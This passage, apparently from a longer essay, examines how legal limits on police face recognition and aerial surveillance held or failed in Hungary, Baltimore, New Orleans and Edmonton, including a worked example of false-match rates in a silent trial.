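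The marches went ahead, and more than 200,000 people attended Budapest Pride, according to its organisers. DW called it a record crowd. The city had declared it a municipal event, and the authorities announced they wouldn't pursue participants. In Pécs, where police had banned the march, they questioned the organiser as a criminal suspect and recommended charges. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that witnesses saw face-recognition vans at both events, and that a year later Hungary's use of the technology remained unchallenged.

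The Hungarian case therefore raised the question of what counts as a significant delay but did not resolve it. The authorities pursued no participants in Budapest, so nobody there had a fine to contest. Euronews' *Hungarian lawmakers vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) reports that lawmakers voted in October 2026 to cut the anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from a law passed under Viktor Orbán. Lifting a ban on Pride would not settle whether police may identify people at another gathering while it is still going on.

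The size of the crowd is also weak evidence of how many people the threat kept away. People who wanted to attend without being recognized had no safe way to do so, because covering your face at a demonstration is a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison. People also remain in the recordings even if they are promised they won't be fined.

### Baltimore's recordings of a whole city

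In 2020 Baltimore police tested planes that could photograph about 90% of the city. A private company flew them in daylight for six months. Its analysts used the pictures to follow people and vehicles to and from the scenes of murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. Each person appeared as a single dot, too small to show a face. The programme's rules barred live tracking, so analysts were supposed to work only from recordings.

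An analyst could still identify a person who appeared only as a dot by following the dot back to the house it had left that morning, or forward until it passed a street camera that showed a face. The planes took roughly one picture a second, so 12 hours of flying would produce about 43,000 pictures of nearly everyone who was outdoors.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, audited the programme and found that its other limits were looser than they had appeared. Some searches were not tied to a crime scene, and the programme kept images for longer than the 45 days police had announced. Both problems matter more than they would in a live system, because analysts who can start a search away from a crime scene can investigate a person instead of a crime, and each extra week of images gives them another week of that person's movements.

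In June 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against the programme by eight votes to seven, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. The majority held that looking at the data was a search, and that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by doing it without a warrant. It relied on *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's decision on phone location records, because the planes had also recorded everyone before anyone was a suspect. The nightly gaps in the recordings made little difference, since most people begin and end the day at home, where an analyst could find them again.

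The dissenting judges considered the system a limited tool for a city with more than 300 murders a year. In their view, police used it to track movements briefly around serious crimes, not to compile anyone's life history. Their argument is weakened by the fact that some searches did not begin at a crime scene. The majority considered both how police had used the recordings so far and what the recordings made possible.

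The Baltimore ruling undermined the belief that analysing recorded images is only mildly intrusive. The ban on live tracking stopped police from following people in real time, but the court objected to the archive, and making police wait longer before using it would not have met that objection. The flights had ended and the city had cancelled the contract before the ruling, so the decision mainly protected people against future programmes of this kind.

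### New Orleans and the private alerts

New Orleans had a clearer limit and broke it. The city council banned police face recognition in 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 to let police search for specific suspects in violent crimes. Police had to send a still image to a state centre, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match before police received a name. This resembles the EU's post identification, with a second person added to catch mistakes.

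In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that officers had been getting live alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer. The group had more than 200 cameras with face recognition around the city. When the system matched a face to the group's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. No examiner at the state centre had to confirm the match first. The newspaper linked the system to at least 34 arrests.

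The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automatic alerts in April, shortly before the article appeared, until the department could establish whether they were legal. The council then considered authorising live face recognition but decided against it. By November 2025, records showed that police had continued to send requests to the network. Requests for help with footage differ from automatic alerts, and some may have been legal, but police were still relying on a system the council had decided not to approve.

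Supporters of live use could point to May 2025, when ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail and the network's cameras helped the authorities find one of them in the French Quarter. A search of recordings two days later would have been much less useful. Gikay's approach would allow live use in such a case, and the EU's exceptions might too, but in New Orleans no elected body had decided when live use was justified.

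Here the limit was clear, but enforcement failed. An alert sent to an officer's phone within seconds was plainly live, however one defines "significant delay". The limit was only a rule about what police should do, and the app remained on their phones. An operator who tells an AI agent not to make payments but leaves it a working login has the same problem. The council also relied on police reports to learn how the department used face recognition, and those reports omitted the alerts. To enforce the limit, the city would have had to close officers' accounts on the app and compare arrest records with the network's own log of alerts.

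Project NOLA's independence made this harder, because the council could restrict the police but didn't control the cameras. European law has a similar gap. The Commission's guidelines say the ban on live identification covers private bodies acting on behalf of the police, which means the police must supervise them and instruct them on all major aspects of the work. A body that detects crime on its own behalf falls outside the ban, although other rules apply to it. A network that chose its own watch list and then tipped off the police might argue that it was acting on its own behalf.

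### Edmonton's silent trial

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that could recognise faces. About 50 officers wore them, and the software looked for roughly 7,000 people on a watch list, most of whom police had flagged as potentially violent, armed or otherwise high-risk. The officers weren't told whether the software had found a match. Other staff reviewed the results later, the Associated Press reported at the time.

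This is a *silent trial*, in which a system runs in real conditions but nobody acts on its output. It is a sensible way to test an alert system because a false match can't lead an officer to draw a gun on the wrong person, and reviewers can examine doubtful matches without the pressure of a street encounter.

One month of data may not be very informative, though. Suppose the cameras record 20,000 faces, 20 of which belong to people on the list. The software finds 18 of those 20 and wrongly matches one in a thousand of the others.

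| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 18 | 20 |
| Not matched | 2 | 19,960 |

More than half of the 38 matches would be wrong, even though the software made the right decision about 99.9% of the faces. With only 20 people on the list, a measured detection rate of 90% would mean the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. Reviewers who looked only at the matches would never learn about the two people the software missed. To find such misses, someone would have to identify the people in the other 19,962 recordings, or police would have to add volunteers' faces to the list and send the volunteers past the cameras.

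A silent trial also can't show what officers will do once the alerts are on. They may trust a wrong match, or approach someone more aggressively because the software has labelled the person dangerous. Turning off the alerts also doesn't protect people who walk past, most of whom have no connection to any crime, because the software still examines their faces. If it compares faces as the camera records, the EU's definition would count this as real-time identification, because the definition depends on when the system identifies someone, not on when an officer finds out. Edmonton is outside the EU, but a European force could not assume that switching off the alerts would make the same trial legal.

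The trial's time limit might not last, even if it worked as intended. The trial was meant to test whether the cameras could eventually warn officers about people nearby, so a good result would be a reason to turn the alerts on. The manufacturer, Axon, had already changed its position once. In 2019 it decided not to put face recognition on its body cameras after its own ethics board advised against it, but six years later it was running this trial.

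The limits of a silent trial last only if a body other than the police and the manufacturer has to approve the next stage. That body could set the required error rates before the trial begins, including separate rates for different ethnic groups, and require police to switch off the cameras' face recognition when the trial ends. Without these safeguards, police could move to live use with little more than a change of settings, because officers are already wearing the cameras and the watch list is already loaded.
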